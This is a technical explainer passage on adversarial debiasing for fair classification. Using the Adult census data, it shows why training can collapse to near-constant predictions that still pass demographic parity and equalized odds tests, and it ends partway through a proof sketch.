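# Why adversarial debiasing can collapse to near-constant predictions and still score well on fairness

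## How adversarial debiasing works

Adversarial debiasing trains a machine learning model so that its predictions reveal little or nothing about a protected attribute, such as a person's sex or race. The procedure trains two models against each other. The predictor learns the task, for example estimating whether an applicant will repay a loan. The adversary learns to predict the protected attribute from the predictor's output. When the adversary succeeds, the procedure adjusts the predictor to make that success less likely. The design is based on generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In those, one network produces artificial images and a second learns to tell them from real ones.

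Deleting the protected attribute from the data is simpler than adversarial debiasing, but it usually fails. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) attribute the failure to "redundant encodings", other features from which a model can infer the attribute. Adversarial debiasing keeps the features and changes how the model uses them.

### The Adult census data

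The running example is the *Adult* dataset (Becker and Kohavi, 1996), because most experiments in this literature use it. It contains 48,842 records of individual Americans, which Becker extracted from 1994 census data. Each record has 14 features, including age, education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute is sex. The data also contain an example of redundant encoding. The values of the "relationship" feature include "Husband" and "Wife", so a model without the sex column can still infer the sex of many married people.

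According to the *uci census codebook*, the standard split has 32,561 training records and 16,281 test records, and 23.93% of all the people earn above $50,000. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists 6,662 of the 21,790 men in the training records (30.6%) and 1,179 of the 10,771 women (10.9%) as earning above that amount.

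In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that used the Adult dataset, and argued that researchers should move on from it. They traced its records to a supplement of the 1994 Current Population Survey and found that $50,000 was a rather extreme threshold, at the 76th percentile of income overall and the 89th among women. When they moved the threshold, both the size of the fairness violations and the cost of correcting them changed substantially, so findings on Adult need some care when applied to other data. Because the threshold is so high, a model that always predicts "no" is right for about three in four people overall and nine in ten women.

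### Predictions and fairness definitions

A soft prediction is a probability, such as 0.30 that a person earns above $50,000. A hard prediction is "yes" if that probability exceeds a threshold t, usually 0.5, and "no" otherwise. Thresholding discards information. If a model outputs 0.10 for every woman and 0.30 for every man, a person's sex can be inferred perfectly from the soft prediction but not from the hard one, which is "no" for everyone at t = 0.5.

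Write Y for the true label (1 for an income above $50,000), Ŷ for the prediction and A for the protected attribute. Four rates describe how a model treats a group a:

- The base rate, P(Y = 1 | A = a), is the share of the group whose true label is positive.
- The selection rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), is the share whom the model predicts positive.
- The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), is the share of the group's high earners whom the model predicts positive.
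- The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), is the same share among the group's other members.

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, the paper behind both of the common software versions, trained an ordinary logistic regression on Adult before they debiased anything. Their counts on the test records give these rates:

| | Women | Men |
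|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 590 of 5,421 (10.9%) | 3,256 of 10,860 (30.0%) |
| Selection rate | 445 of 5,421 (8.2%) | 2,759 of 10,860 (25.4%) |
| True positive rate | 325 of 590 (55.1%) | 2,062 of 3,256 (63.3%) |
| False positive rate | 120 of 4,831 (2.5%) | 697 of 7,604 (9.2%) |

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man)

The difference between the two sides is the demographic parity gap. For this logistic regression it is 17.2 percentage points.

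Equalized odds requires Ŷ and A to be independent among people with the same true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = man), for y = 0 and y = 1

The logistic regression misses this condition by 8.2 points among high earners (y = 1) and 6.7 points among the rest. Equal opportunity applies the condition only where y = 1, on the view that fairness depends on how the model treats people who merit the good outcome, so only the 8.2 points count here.

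Hardt and colleagues proposed the last two definitions because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A perfect predictor, with Ŷ = Y for everyone, selects each group at its base rate, so on the Adult test records it would violate demographic parity by 19 points. It would still satisfy equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues also extended the definitions to soft predictions and showed that if these satisfy equalized odds, so do the hard predictions at any threshold. But hard predictions can satisfy equalized odds at one threshold when the soft predictions don't, as with the model that outputs 0.10 and 0.30.

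### One training step

Training uses small batches of records. For each person in a batch, the predictor computes a soft prediction Ŷ from the features X. The adversary takes Ŷ but not X, and computes the probability that the person is a man. Each model has a loss, normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the true answer. L_Y is the predictor's task loss, and L_A is the adversary's loss.

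Training then makes two adjustments. The first changes the adversary's weights to lower L_A, which makes the adversary better at predicting sex from Ŷ. The second holds the adversary fixed and changes the predictor's weights to lower L_Y and raise L_A. Both adjustments repeat with the next batch. Some versions adjust the adversary several times for each predictor adjustment, so that it keeps up with changes in the predictor.

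The adversary has to work on soft predictions, which are probabilities. A tiny change in the predictor's weights hardly ever flips a yes to a no, so hard (yes-or-no) predictions would supply no gradient to show which way to move the weights. Most fairness tests count yeses and noes, however, so they measure something different from what the adversary acts on.

The adversary's inputs depend on the definition of fairness. It gets only the predictor's output Ŷ for demographic parity, but also gets the true label Y for equalized odds. Y already carries information about sex, since men make up 67% of the people in the Adult training records but 85% of those with incomes above $50,000. The adversary can use this information whatever the predictor does, so the predictor can raise the adversary's loss L_A only by removing the information about sex that Ŷ adds to Y. For equal opportunity, the adversary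 trains only on people with Y = 1.

In their experiment on Adult, Zhang and colleagues also gave the adversary a learned number c that sharpens the soft prediction. When c is very large, the sharpened value is close to 0 or 1, so the adversary can approximate the hard prediction while still passing a gradient back, which narrows the mismatch.

### The objective

Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, wrote the two aims as one quantity:

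L_Y − λ L_A

The predictor's weights are trained to minimise the task loss minus λ times the adversary's loss, while the adversary's weights are trained to maximise it. The adversary weight λ sets how much the task loss can rise for a given rise in the adversary's loss. At λ = 0, the adversary has no influence on the predictor. Louppe and colleagues had particle physics in mind, where the "protected attribute" is an unknown property of the measuring conditions that should not affect a classifier's output, but they noted that the same mathematics applies to fairness.

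As an invented example, suppose that λ = 1 and that a woman earns less than $50,000. The predictor outputs 0.08 for her, and the adversary gives a probability of 0.80 that she is a woman. The task loss is −ln 0.92 = 0.08 and the adversary's loss is −ln 0.80 = 0.22, so the objective is 0.08 − 0.22 = −0.14. If a change in weights then raises the predictor's output to 0.20 and the adversary's probability drops to 0.50, the task loss rises to 0.22 and the adversary's loss to 0.69. The objective falls to −0.47, which counts as an improvement even though the prediction is further from the truth.

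The predictor can gain only a limited amount this way. Louppe and colleagues showed that if the adversary is flexible enough and reaches its optimum, its loss equals the conditional entropy H(A|Ŷ), the uncertainty about A that remains once Ŷ is known. This can't exceed H(A), the uncertainty about A without any prediction, and it equals H(A) exactly when Ŷ and A are independent. With 67% men, H(A) is about 0.635 in natural logarithms. An adversary with that loss does no better than one that answers "67% likely to be a man" for every person. A weak or badly trained adversary can also have a loss of 0.635 while Ŷ still reveals sex, so that loss is evidence of independence only if the adversary is good.

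Sometimes a predictor exists that is both as accurate as possible and independent of A, and the adversary then only selects it from among the most accurate predictors. When base rates differ between groups, as they do on Adult, demographic parity rules out such a predictor, so the two terms conflict.

### The three-term update

Let g be the gradient of the task loss L_Y with respect to the predictor's weights, and h the gradient of the adversary's loss L_A with respect to the same weights. A gradient points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest, so training steps go the opposite way. Straightforward descent on L_Y − λL_A moves the predictor's weights against g − λh. Zhang and colleagues move them against

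g − proj_h(g) − λh, where proj_h(g) = (g·h / ‖h‖²) h

They write α for λ and let it grow during training. The first term, g, lowers the task loss and would be the whole update in ordinary training. The middle term subtracts the part of g that lies along h, so that learning the task does not also help the adversary. The last term raises the adversary's loss. Without it, they argue, the predictor would never actively raise that loss, and the randomness of the batches would probably lower it.

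In a two-weight example, let the task-loss gradient be g = (3, 4), the adversary-loss gradient be h = (1, 0), λ = 1, and the step size be a small number η. Without the projection, the update steps against (2, 4). To a first approximation, this lowers the task loss by 22η, but it also lowers the adversary's loss by 2η, when the method is meant to raise it. With the projection, the update steps against (−1, 4), which raises the adversary's loss by η and lowers the task loss by 13η.

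Without projection, the adversary's loss changes by η(λ‖h‖² − g·h), which is negative when the task gradient g satisfies g·h > λ‖h‖². The projection cancels the g·h term, leaving ηλ‖h‖², which is positive as long as h is not zero. It also cancels this term when learning the task would by itself have raised the adversary's loss. In practice the guarantee is only approximate. Zhang and colleagues trained with the optimiser Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so the task part of the step may no longer be at right angles to h.

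### Gradient reversal, and where the adversary sits

An older implementation needs no special update. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) aimed to train classifiers that keep working when the data change, for instance from synthetic images to real photographs. The adversary predicted which of the two sources an example came from, and a gradient reversal layer sat between the predictor's inner layers and the adversary. On the forward pass, when the network computes its outputs, this layer passes its input on unchanged. On the backward pass, when gradients flow from the losses to the weights, it multiplies them by a negative number, −λ. Standard software can then minimise both losses at once. The adversary's own weights receive the true gradient and improve, while the layers below the reversal layer receive the reversed gradient and change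 to make the adversary worse. Those layers follow g − λh, the version without projection.

Beutel and colleagues applied gradient reversal to the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute. Like Ganin and colleagues, they attached the adversary to a hidden layer, which in their model is a list of 128 numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. Both Zhang and colleagues and Louppe and colleagues instead attached the adversary to the output, which is a single number for a yes-or-no task.

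Where the adversary is attached affects both what must be independent of sex and which weights the adversary trains. If the hidden layer is independent of sex, then anything the network computes from that layer alone, including the final prediction, is independent too. The converse fails because a hidden layer may carry a person's sex even when the output doesn't use it. Beutel and colleagues therefore thought independence in the hidden layer was a stronger condition than equal outcomes, one that helps ensure fairness but may reduce accuracy. Louppe and colleagues noted that it is unnecessary if the aim is only to make the output independent. An adversary on the output sends its gradient through every layer of the predictor, whereas one on a hidden layer reaches only the layers up to that point, and the final layers are trained on the task loss alone.

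### The two common software versions

Most people who use the method get it from one of two open-source Python libraries, AIF360 (short for AI Fairness 360, originally from IBM) and Fairlearn. Both implement the method of Zhang and colleagues. Their default settings have little in common:

| Setting | AIF360 | Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary weight λ | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Passes over the training data | 50 | 1 |
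| Batch size | 128 | 32 |
| Predictor | one hidden layer, 200 units | no hidden layer |
| Starting learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Input to the adversary | Ŷ and Y | Ŷ alone; Y as well on request |

On the Adult training records, the default settings give about 12,700 predictor updates in AIF360 and about 1,000 in Fairlearn, and Fairlearn's adversary weight is ten times as large. Two researchers who both report "adversarial debiasing with default settings" may therefore have run quite different experiments.

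Even the fairness aim can be unclear. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, lists demographic parity as the aim of the AIF360 version. But in the AIF360 source code, at least in an early release, the adversary receives the true label along with the prediction, which is the setup for equalized odds. A smaller source of confusion is the label coding in Fairlearn's user guide, *Adversarial Mitigation*, which also uses the Adult dataset with sex as the protected attribute. Its example code treats an income of $50,000 or less as the positive label, so a selection rate near 1 there means the model predicts that almost everyone earns $50,000 or less.

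With either library and either position for the adversary, training can end in a predictor that gives almost everyone the same answer, whatever their features. Such a predictor passes the group fairness tests defined above but is useless for the task.

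## Why a constant prediction passes group fairness tests

Group fairness tests compare the predictions for one group with those for another. If a model gives everyone the same prediction, there is no difference to find, however poor the predictions are.

### The proof

If a model makes the same hard prediction for everyone, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is 0 in every group or 1 in every group, so selection rates are equal and demographic parity holds. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is also equal across groups for each true label y, so the model satisfies equalized odds. It therefore satisfies equal opportunity, which requires this equality only for y = 1. A constant soft prediction, such as 0.24 for everyone, is also independent of A, and any threshold turns it into a constant hard prediction.

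*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) writes demographic parity and equalized odds as equations between a predictor's average outputs. With two groups there are six equations, and each becomes c = c when the predictor always outputs a constant c.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss et al., 2017) plots a classifier's false positive rate against its false negative rate (1 minus the true positive rate), separately for each group. A constant prediction c has a false positive rate of c and a false negative rate of 1 − c, so all constant predictions lie on the line where the two rates add up to 1. Classifiers that do better than chance lie below that line. Equalized odds requires the two groups' points to coincide, but they can do so anywhere, including on the line.

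A constant prediction also carries no information about the protected attribute A, so the best adversary's loss is H(A), the highest value it can have. If the adversary also receives the true label, the highest value is H(A|Y), about 0.609 on the Adult training records, and a constant reaches that too. Other predictors can at best match a constant on this score.

### What the guarantees of Zhang and colleagues cover

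Zhang and colleagues proved three propositions about their method. Proposition 1 concerns the end of training. Write L_A(W, U) for the adversary's loss when the predictor has weights W and the adversary has weights U, and suppose that training converges to W\* and U\*. The proof needs two other sets of weights. At W₀, the predictor gives the same output for every input, for example because all its weights are zero. At U₀, the adversary ignores the prediction and does as well as any adversary can against a constant. The proposition also assumes that L_A is convex in U and concave in W. The proof is one chain:

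L_A(W\*, U₀) ≥ L_A(W\*, U\*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U\*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U₀) = L_A(W\*, U₀)

- L_A(W\*, U₀) ≥ L_A(W\*, U\*), because otherwise the adversary could lower its loss by moving towards U₀, and training would not have converged.
- L_A(W\*, U\*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U\*), because otherwise the predictor could raise the adversary's loss by moving towards the constant.
- L_A(W₀, U\*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U₀), because U₀ is the best adversary against a constant.
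- L_A(W₀, U₀) = L_A(W\*, U₀), because an adversary that ignores the prediction has the same loss whatever the predictor does.

The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal, and the adversary gains nothing from seeing the prediction. The constant predictor W₀ is the argument's reference point, and it trivially satisfies the conclusion. The task loss L_Y does not appear in the chain, so the proposition gives no way to distinguish a useful predictor from a constant one.

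Propositions 2 and 3 show that predictions are fair when an optimal adversary fails. Proposition 2 uses the same fact as Louppe and colleagues, that an optimal adversary's loss reaches H(A) only if Ŷ and A are independent. Proposition 3 does the same for equalized odds, with H(A|Y) in place of H(A). A constant prediction meets both conditions.

Zhang and colleagues expect that the predictor "should still perform well on the target task" because training also lowers the task loss. This held in their Adult experiment, where accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%, but their propositions do not guarantee it. The fairness guarantee depends on convexity and concavity assumptions that, as they acknowledge, most neural networks violate. They also acknowledge that convergence is hard to guarantee in theory and in practice.

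### Predictions that are almost constant

A collapsed model may still give a few people a different answer. Suppose it predicts "yes" for a share q of everyone, and the smaller group makes up a share s of the data. The demographic parity gap is at most q/s, which occurs when every "yes" goes to the smaller group and the other group's selection rate is 0. Women make up 33% of the Adult dataset, so if the model predicts "yes" for 1% of everyone, the gap between women and men is at most about 3 percentage points.

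The corresponding bound for true positive rates is much looser, because it divides by a smaller number. A group's true positive rate is at most q divided by the share of all people who belong to that group and have a positive label. High-earning women are only 3.6% of the Adult test records, so the same q = 1% allows a gap of almost 28 points. The table shows what happens when a model predicts "yes" for 163 of the 16,281 people in the test records, all from one category:

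| Who gets the 163 "yes" predictions | Demographic parity gap | True positive rate gap | False positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-earning women (590) | 3.0 points | 27.6 points | 0 |
| High-earning men (3,256) | 1.5 points | 5.0 points | 0 |
| Other women (4,831) | 3.0 points | 0 | 3.4 points |
| Other men (7,604) | 1.5 points | 0 | 2.1 points |

A near-constant model always has a small demographic parity gap but can fail equalized odds badly. The 27.6-point gap in true positive rates is an unlikely worst case, since ordinary models trained on Adult select men more often than women. If all 163 "yes" predictions go to high-earning men, the gap is 5 points. The gap is guaranteed to stay below 1 point only if the model predicts "yes" for at most five people. The gaps are the same if the model instead predicts "no" for those 163 people and "yes" for everyone else.

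Soft predictions can also be nearly constant and still reveal each person's group. If a model outputs 0.23 for every woman and 0.25 for every man, the demographic parity gap is 0 at a threshold of 0.5, and the average soft predictions differ by only 0.02.

*Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures that use the whole distribution of soft predictions. One is the area between the two groups' density curves, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that don't overlap. Squeezing all predictions into a narrow band leaves this area unchanged, so it is 2 in the example. The other is the demographic parity gap averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In the example it is only 0.02, because the gap is zero except at thresholds between 0.23 and 0.25. A model that predicts an exact constant scores 0 on both measures.

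Han and colleagues tested adversarial debiasing on Adult with sex as the protected attribute. It lowered the demographic parity gap from 21.84 points to 0.31, and the difference in average soft predictions from 25.93 points to 0.56. The area between the density curves fell only from 0.99 to 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.43 over ten runs. Accuracy was 76.34%, about the same as always predicting "no". The models appear to have made nearly constant predictions that often still carried information about sex, although density curves are hard to estimate when most predictions lie close together.

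### Measures that a constant fails or leaves undefined

Other fairness measures are affected by a constant prediction. The table uses base rates from *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019), which reports 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women in a slightly smaller version of Adult with 45,222 records.

| Measure: what must be equal across groups | "No" for everyone | "Yes" for everyone |
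|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity: selection rates | passes | passes |
| Equal opportunity: true positive rates | passes | passes |
| Equalized odds: true and false positive rates | passes | passes |
| Selection-rate ratio: one group's rate divided by the other's should be near 1 | undefined (0/0) | passes (1/1) |
| Accuracy parity: error rates | fails by 0.197 | fails by 0.197 |
| Predictive parity, positive part: P(Y = 1) among people predicted "yes" | undefined | fails by 0.197 |
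| Predictive parity, negative part: P(Y = 1) among people predicted "no" | fails by 0.197 | undefined |

A model that always predicts "no" is wrong about exactly the people with positive labels, so its error rate in each group is that group's base rate, which is 0.310 for one group in Adult and 0.113 for the other. A model that always predicts "yes" has error rates of 0.690 and 0.887. In both cases the error rates differ by 0.197. This gap would be conspicuous, because when Zhao and Gordon trained models on Adult with and without an adversary, the error gap stayed between 0.106 and 0.116, even though the demographic parity gap varied between 0.028 and 0.190. They also proved that under exact demographic parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates.

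The ratio of two groups' selection rates is undefined when a model always predicts "no" and unstable when it almost always does. If a model predicts "yes" for 12 of the 10,860 men and 3 of the 5,421 women in the Adult test records, the women's selection rate is half the men's, which fails the common rule that the ratio should be at least 80%. The difference between the rates is only 0.06 percentage points, which passes any reasonable test. Reporting only the difference would hide this disparity, but the ratio alone would make 15 predictions look like a serious bias.

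Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, define predictive parity only for predictors that are not constant, because a constant always leaves one of the criterion's two parts undefined. Sufficiency, a related criterion, avoids this problem because it requires Y and A to be independent only given predictions that actually occur. A constant satisfies sufficiency only if the groups have equal base rates, so it fails on Adult, where the base rates differ. But a useless model can still satisfy sufficiency. Benger and Ligett point out that a model that outputs each person's group does so, and such a model violates demographic parity as badly as possible.

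Predicted probabilities are calibrated for a group if, among members given a prediction of 0.30, 30% have a positive label, and likewise for every other value. Pleiss and colleagues note that the only constant calibrated for a group is its base rate, the share of its members with a positive label. Women and men have different base rates on Adult, so no single constant is calibrated for both. The overall base rate, about 0.246, is 0.13 too high for women and 0.06 too low for men.

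All these failures occur because women and men have different base rates. If their base rates were the same, a constant prediction would pass every measure in the table that is defined for it, but it would be just as useless.

### Passing two tests at once

When base rates differ, demographic parity and equalized odds together provide a warning that neither gives alone. Suppose that equalized odds holds exactly, so that both groups have the true positive rate T and the false positive rate F. If group a has base rate μ_a, its selection rate is

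μ_a T + (1 − μ_a) F = F + μ_a (T − F)

The demographic parity gap is therefore the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between T and F. If the gap is zero and the base rates differ, T must equal F, so the model predicts "yes" equally often for people with positive and negative labels. A constant prediction meets this condition, and so does a coin toss. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) likewise traces the conflict between the two criteria to unequal base rates and finds no conflict when the base rates are equal.

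Base rates in the Adult test records differ by 19.1 points, so a model that satisfies equalized odds with a demographic parity gap of 1 point can have a true positive rate only about 5 points above its false positive rate. The debiased model of Zhang and colleagues came close to equalized odds with true positive rates of about 56% and false positive rates of about 7%. The formula predicts a demographic parity gap of roughly 9 points at those rates, and the paper's counts show an actual gap of 10.0 points. Judged on demographic parity alone, this useful model looks much less fair than a constant prediction.

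*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows that if only the groups' base rates change in a new population, equalized odds is unaffected, but demographic parity and predictive parity can drift. For a constant prediction, T − F in the formula is zero, so demographic parity does not drift either, and repeating the usual tests on new data will not reveal that the prediction is constant.

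### Accuracy and class imbalance

Accuracy is a poor way to detect a useless model when one label is much more common than the other. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2021) calls the accuracy of the best constant prediction "trivial accuracy" and treats it as a very low minimum that any properly trained classifier should exceed. Trivial accuracy equals the share of the more common label, which is 76.4% on the Adult test records. The ordinary logistic regression of Zhang and colleagues reached 86.0%. Replacing it with a constant would discard everything it had learned but lower accuracy by less than 10 points, which a reader could mistake for the normal effect of making a model fairer.

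Collapsing to a constant prediction lowers accuracy less when the labels are more uneven. Han and colleagues also used KDD Census, another income dataset, in which about 94% of people have the same label. With sex as the protected attribute, adversarial debiasing lowered the demographic parity gap from 4.75 points to 0.35, while accuracy fell only from 94.84% to 93.66%. A constant prediction would have scored about 94% with a gap of zero, so accuracy and the gap alone cannot show whether the debiased model was still useful. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two labels) and AUC are both 0.5 for any constant, so a constant cannot score well on them.

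Imbalance affects the fairness measures as well. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) examined all of the more than 553 million possible sets of results for 56 people in two groups. They counted how often each of six measures showed perfect fairness, a difference of exactly zero. For equal opportunity, this became more common when there were few positive labels. If each group has only one person with a positive label, for example, each true positive rate can only be 0 or 1, so the two rates often match by chance. Perfect fairness was possible at every level of accuracy.

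Demographic parity and accuracy parity were the most stable of the six measures as the balance of labels changed, and predictive parity was the least stable. Brzezinski and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained six kinds of classifier on samples of 1,100 people from the Adult dataset. But a stable measure does not necessarily detect a constant prediction. Demographic parity and accuracy parity had identical distributions over all the possible results, yet a constant prediction always passes demographic parity and fails accuracy parity whenever base rates differ.

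Brzezinski and colleagues caution that using only 56 people may exaggerate how often perfect fairness and undefined values occur. They also counted every possible result as equally likely, but real classifiers produce some results more often than others. Chance matches should be much rarer on the full Adult test set, which has 590 high-earning women, than in a small medical or hiring dataset with a handful of positive cases in each group.

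## When the training objective itself prefers a constant

The predictor is trained to minimise L_Y − λL_A, so a constant prediction is not necessarily optimal just because it passes the main group fairness tests. If some useful predictor has a lower objective value than every constant, a run that ends in a constant has failed to find it. Otherwise, the run has minimised the objective as designed.

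### The comparison in terms of information

The comparison is exact if we assume a perfect adversary, whose loss is H(A|Ŷ), and a predictor whose outputs are calibrated for the population as a whole. The task loss is then H(Y|Ŷ), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the prediction is known.

The mutual information I(Ŷ;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Ŷ) measures how much the prediction reduces uncertainty about the label, and I(Ŷ;A) does the same for the protected attribute. Substituting both gives

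L_Y − λL_A = [H(Y) − λH(A)] − I(Ŷ;Y) + λI(Ŷ;A)

The bracket is the objective of a constant set at the overall base rate, which carries no information about either variable. The constant therefore has the lower objective exactly when

λ I(Ŷ;A) > I(Ŷ;Y)

Every predictor thus has a break-even weight, I(Ŷ;Y) / I(Ŷ;A), above which a constant beats it. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) uses the same two quantities as the axes of a plane, with constants at the "informationless" corner. With I(Ŷ;Y) on the vertical axis, the break-even weight is the slope of the line from that corner to the predictor's point.

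Without the two assumptions, a constant scores better on the training objective when λ(H(A) − L_A) > H(Y) − L_Y, where L_A and L_Y are the measured losses. Poor calibration raises L_Y, which lowers the break-even weight. A weak adversary has a higher L_A than a perfect one, which raises the break-even weight.

### The comparison on Adult

The test counts that Zhang and colleagues published for their two models are enough to calculate this. The calculation treats the hard predictions as the output and assumes a demographic parity penalty. For the ordinary logistic regression, a "yes" then stands for a probability of 0.745, the share of people predicted "yes" who earn above $50,000, and a "no" stands for 0.112. Information is in nats (using natural logarithms), and H(Y) is 0.547.

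| Predictor | Accuracy | I(Ŷ;Y) | I(Ŷ;A) | A constant is better above λ = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 86.0% | 0.154 | 0.023 | 6.6 |
| Debiased model | 84.5% | 0.127 | 0.008 | 16 |
| Equal-rate rule | 80.3% | 0.052 | 0 | never |
| Constant "no" | 76.4% | 0 | 0 | |

The debiased model has the higher break-even weight because I(Ŷ;A), the information the predictions carry about sex, shrinks roughly with the square of the demographic parity gap. Debiasing cut the gap from 17.2 points to 10.0, which is 58% of its original size, and cut the information about sex to 34% of its original value. The predictions still kept 83% of their information about income.

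The equal-rate rule, built from the same counts, keeps all 445 of the ordinary regression's "yes" predictions for women and a random 32% of those for men, so that both selection rates are 8.2%. The rule is crude, because a higher threshold for men would do better than random deletion. But its predictions carry information about income and none about sex, and it is 4 points more accurate than a constant. It becomes better than the ordinary regression at λ = 4.4 and better than the debiased model at λ = 9.5, both smaller values than a constant requires. So even when λ is large enough for a constant to beat both trained models on Adult, a constant is not the best predictor available.

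These weights don't apply to Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Their α is part of the three-term update, which is not plain descent on L_Y − λL_A. α grew as the square root of the step number while the step size shrank. If α were read as λ, it would have passed 16 after about 260 steps, yet the model did not collapse.

Their target was also equalized odds, so the penalty depends on I(Ŷ;A|Y), the information about sex that the prediction adds to the label. This is about 0.008 nats for the ordinary regression and 0.00005 nats for the debiased model, which gives break-even weights of about 19 and 2,700. The estimate of 2,700 is very uncertain because neither of the debiased model's remaining gaps between women and men was statistically significant. With break-even weights this high, training for equalized odds was unlikely to favor a constant.

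### What demographic parity must cost

Part of the accuracy lost to debiasing is unavoidable when base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon showed in three steps that if two groups have the same selection rate, their error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the base rates and s the shared selection rate.

- A group's error rate is the average of |Y − Ŷ|, which is at least the absolute value of the average of Y − Ŷ. For group a, that is |μ_a − s|.
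- The sum of the two error rates is therefore at least |μ₀ − s| + |μ₁ − s|.
- By the triangle inequality, this is at least |μ₀ − μ₁|, whatever s is.

At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half of |μ₀ − μ₁|. Allowing the selection rates to differ by Δ lowers the bound on the sum of the two groups' error rates to |μ₀ − μ₁| − Δ.

Zhao and Gordon used an extreme case to show that the bound is tight. Everyone in one group is positive and everyone in the other is negative, so the base rates differ by 1. A constant prediction has an error rate of 0 in one group and 1 in the other, and their sum of 1 is the lowest that any predictor with equal selection rates can achieve. A constant "no" also attains the bound in the milder case where one group has no positive labels.

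Adult is far from these cases. In the version of the data that Zhao and Gordon used, the bound is 0.197, while the error rates of a constant "no" add up to 0.423. If the features determined every label, a classifier could satisfy demographic parity on the test records by raising the women's selection rate to 30.0%, the men's base rate. It would misclassify 6.4% of people, compared with 23.6% for a constant "no".

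The bound counts both groups equally, whatever their sizes. Zhao and colleagues derived a version for cross-entropy that takes size into account. If the prediction is independent of A, the task loss is at least |μ₀ − μ₁| · H(A), even when the features determine the label. This minimum loss is highest for groups of equal size, since otherwise the classifier can make most of its errors in the smaller group. On the Adult test records it is 0.12 nats, so a fair prediction can remove at most 0.425 of the 0.547 nats of uncertainty about income. The attainable reduction is smaller because real features don't determine income, but the loss required by demographic parity itself is less than a quarter of the total uncertainty.

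### A fair and useful predictor in a toy scenario

Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data, for which the best possible accuracies can be calculated. Each person belongs to group r = 0 or r = 1 with equal probability. A hidden quantity v is normally distributed with mean r and variance 1, and u and w are each v plus separate noise of variance 1. The predictor sees r and u. The label is 1 if w is positive.

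Ordinary logistic regression learned roughly σ(0.7u + 0.7r), where σ turns a score into a probability. It predicts "yes" when u + r > 0, which selects 50% of group 0 and 92% of group 1. Adding an adversary for demographic parity changed the model to roughly σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6), which predicts "yes" when u − r > −1. Subtracting r removes the group difference from u, so u − r has the same distribution in both groups and the rule selects 76% of each.

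| Rule | Group 0 accuracy | Group 1 accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" if u + r > 0 | 66.7% | 77.6% | 72.1% |
| "Yes" if u − r > −1 | 62.7% | 74.7% | 68.7% |
| "Yes" for everyone | 50.0% | 76.0% | 63.0% |

The fair rule lowers accuracy by 3.4 points but is still 5.7 points more accurate than the best constant. It is the most accurate rule under demographic parity. At its cut-off, a person in group 0 has a 34% chance of a positive label and a person in group 1 has a 66% chance, so selecting one more or one fewer person from each group would add as many errors as correct predictions.

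Wilms and Heitz (2026) proved in *Fairness vs Performance* that, for a wide class of fairness measures, the best trade-offs come from applying group-specific thresholds to each person's probability of a positive outcome. The best thresholds depend on the population, the utilities and the fairness measure, but not on the training method. A constant prediction is the case in which nobody, or everybody, passes their group's threshold, so whether it is the best choice doesn't depend on the training method either.

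Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give the thresholds for an objective that adds λ times the demographic parity gap to the error rate. The threshold is 1/2 + λ/(2π) for the group with the higher selection rate and 1/2 − λ/(2π) for the other group, where π is the group's share of the population. In the toy scenario, λ = 0.16 gives the thresholds of 0.66 and 0.34. They also proved that exact parity never needs a λ above the larger group's share, which is 0.67 on Adult. Once parity is reached, raising λ has no further effect if the penalty is on the absolute gap. An adversary's penalty shrinks with the square of the gap, so λ has to keep growing to remove the last few points of the gap.

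### When equal opportunity rules out anything better than a constant

When the features determine the label, a perfect predictor is possible and satisfies equal opportunity, so this definition doesn't favour a constant. But Pinzón and colleagues proved that when the features leave the label partly random, there are populations in which no classifier with equal true positive rates is more accurate than the best constant.

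Their construction divides group 0 into parts 1 and 2 and treats group 1 as a single part 3. Part j makes up a share P_j of the population, and a share Q_j of its members have positive labels. The result follows from five conditions:

- Every P_j and Q_j is strictly between 0 and 1.
- "Yes" for everyone is more accurate than "no" for everyone.
- Q₁ is below 1/2, while Q₂ and Q₃ are above it.
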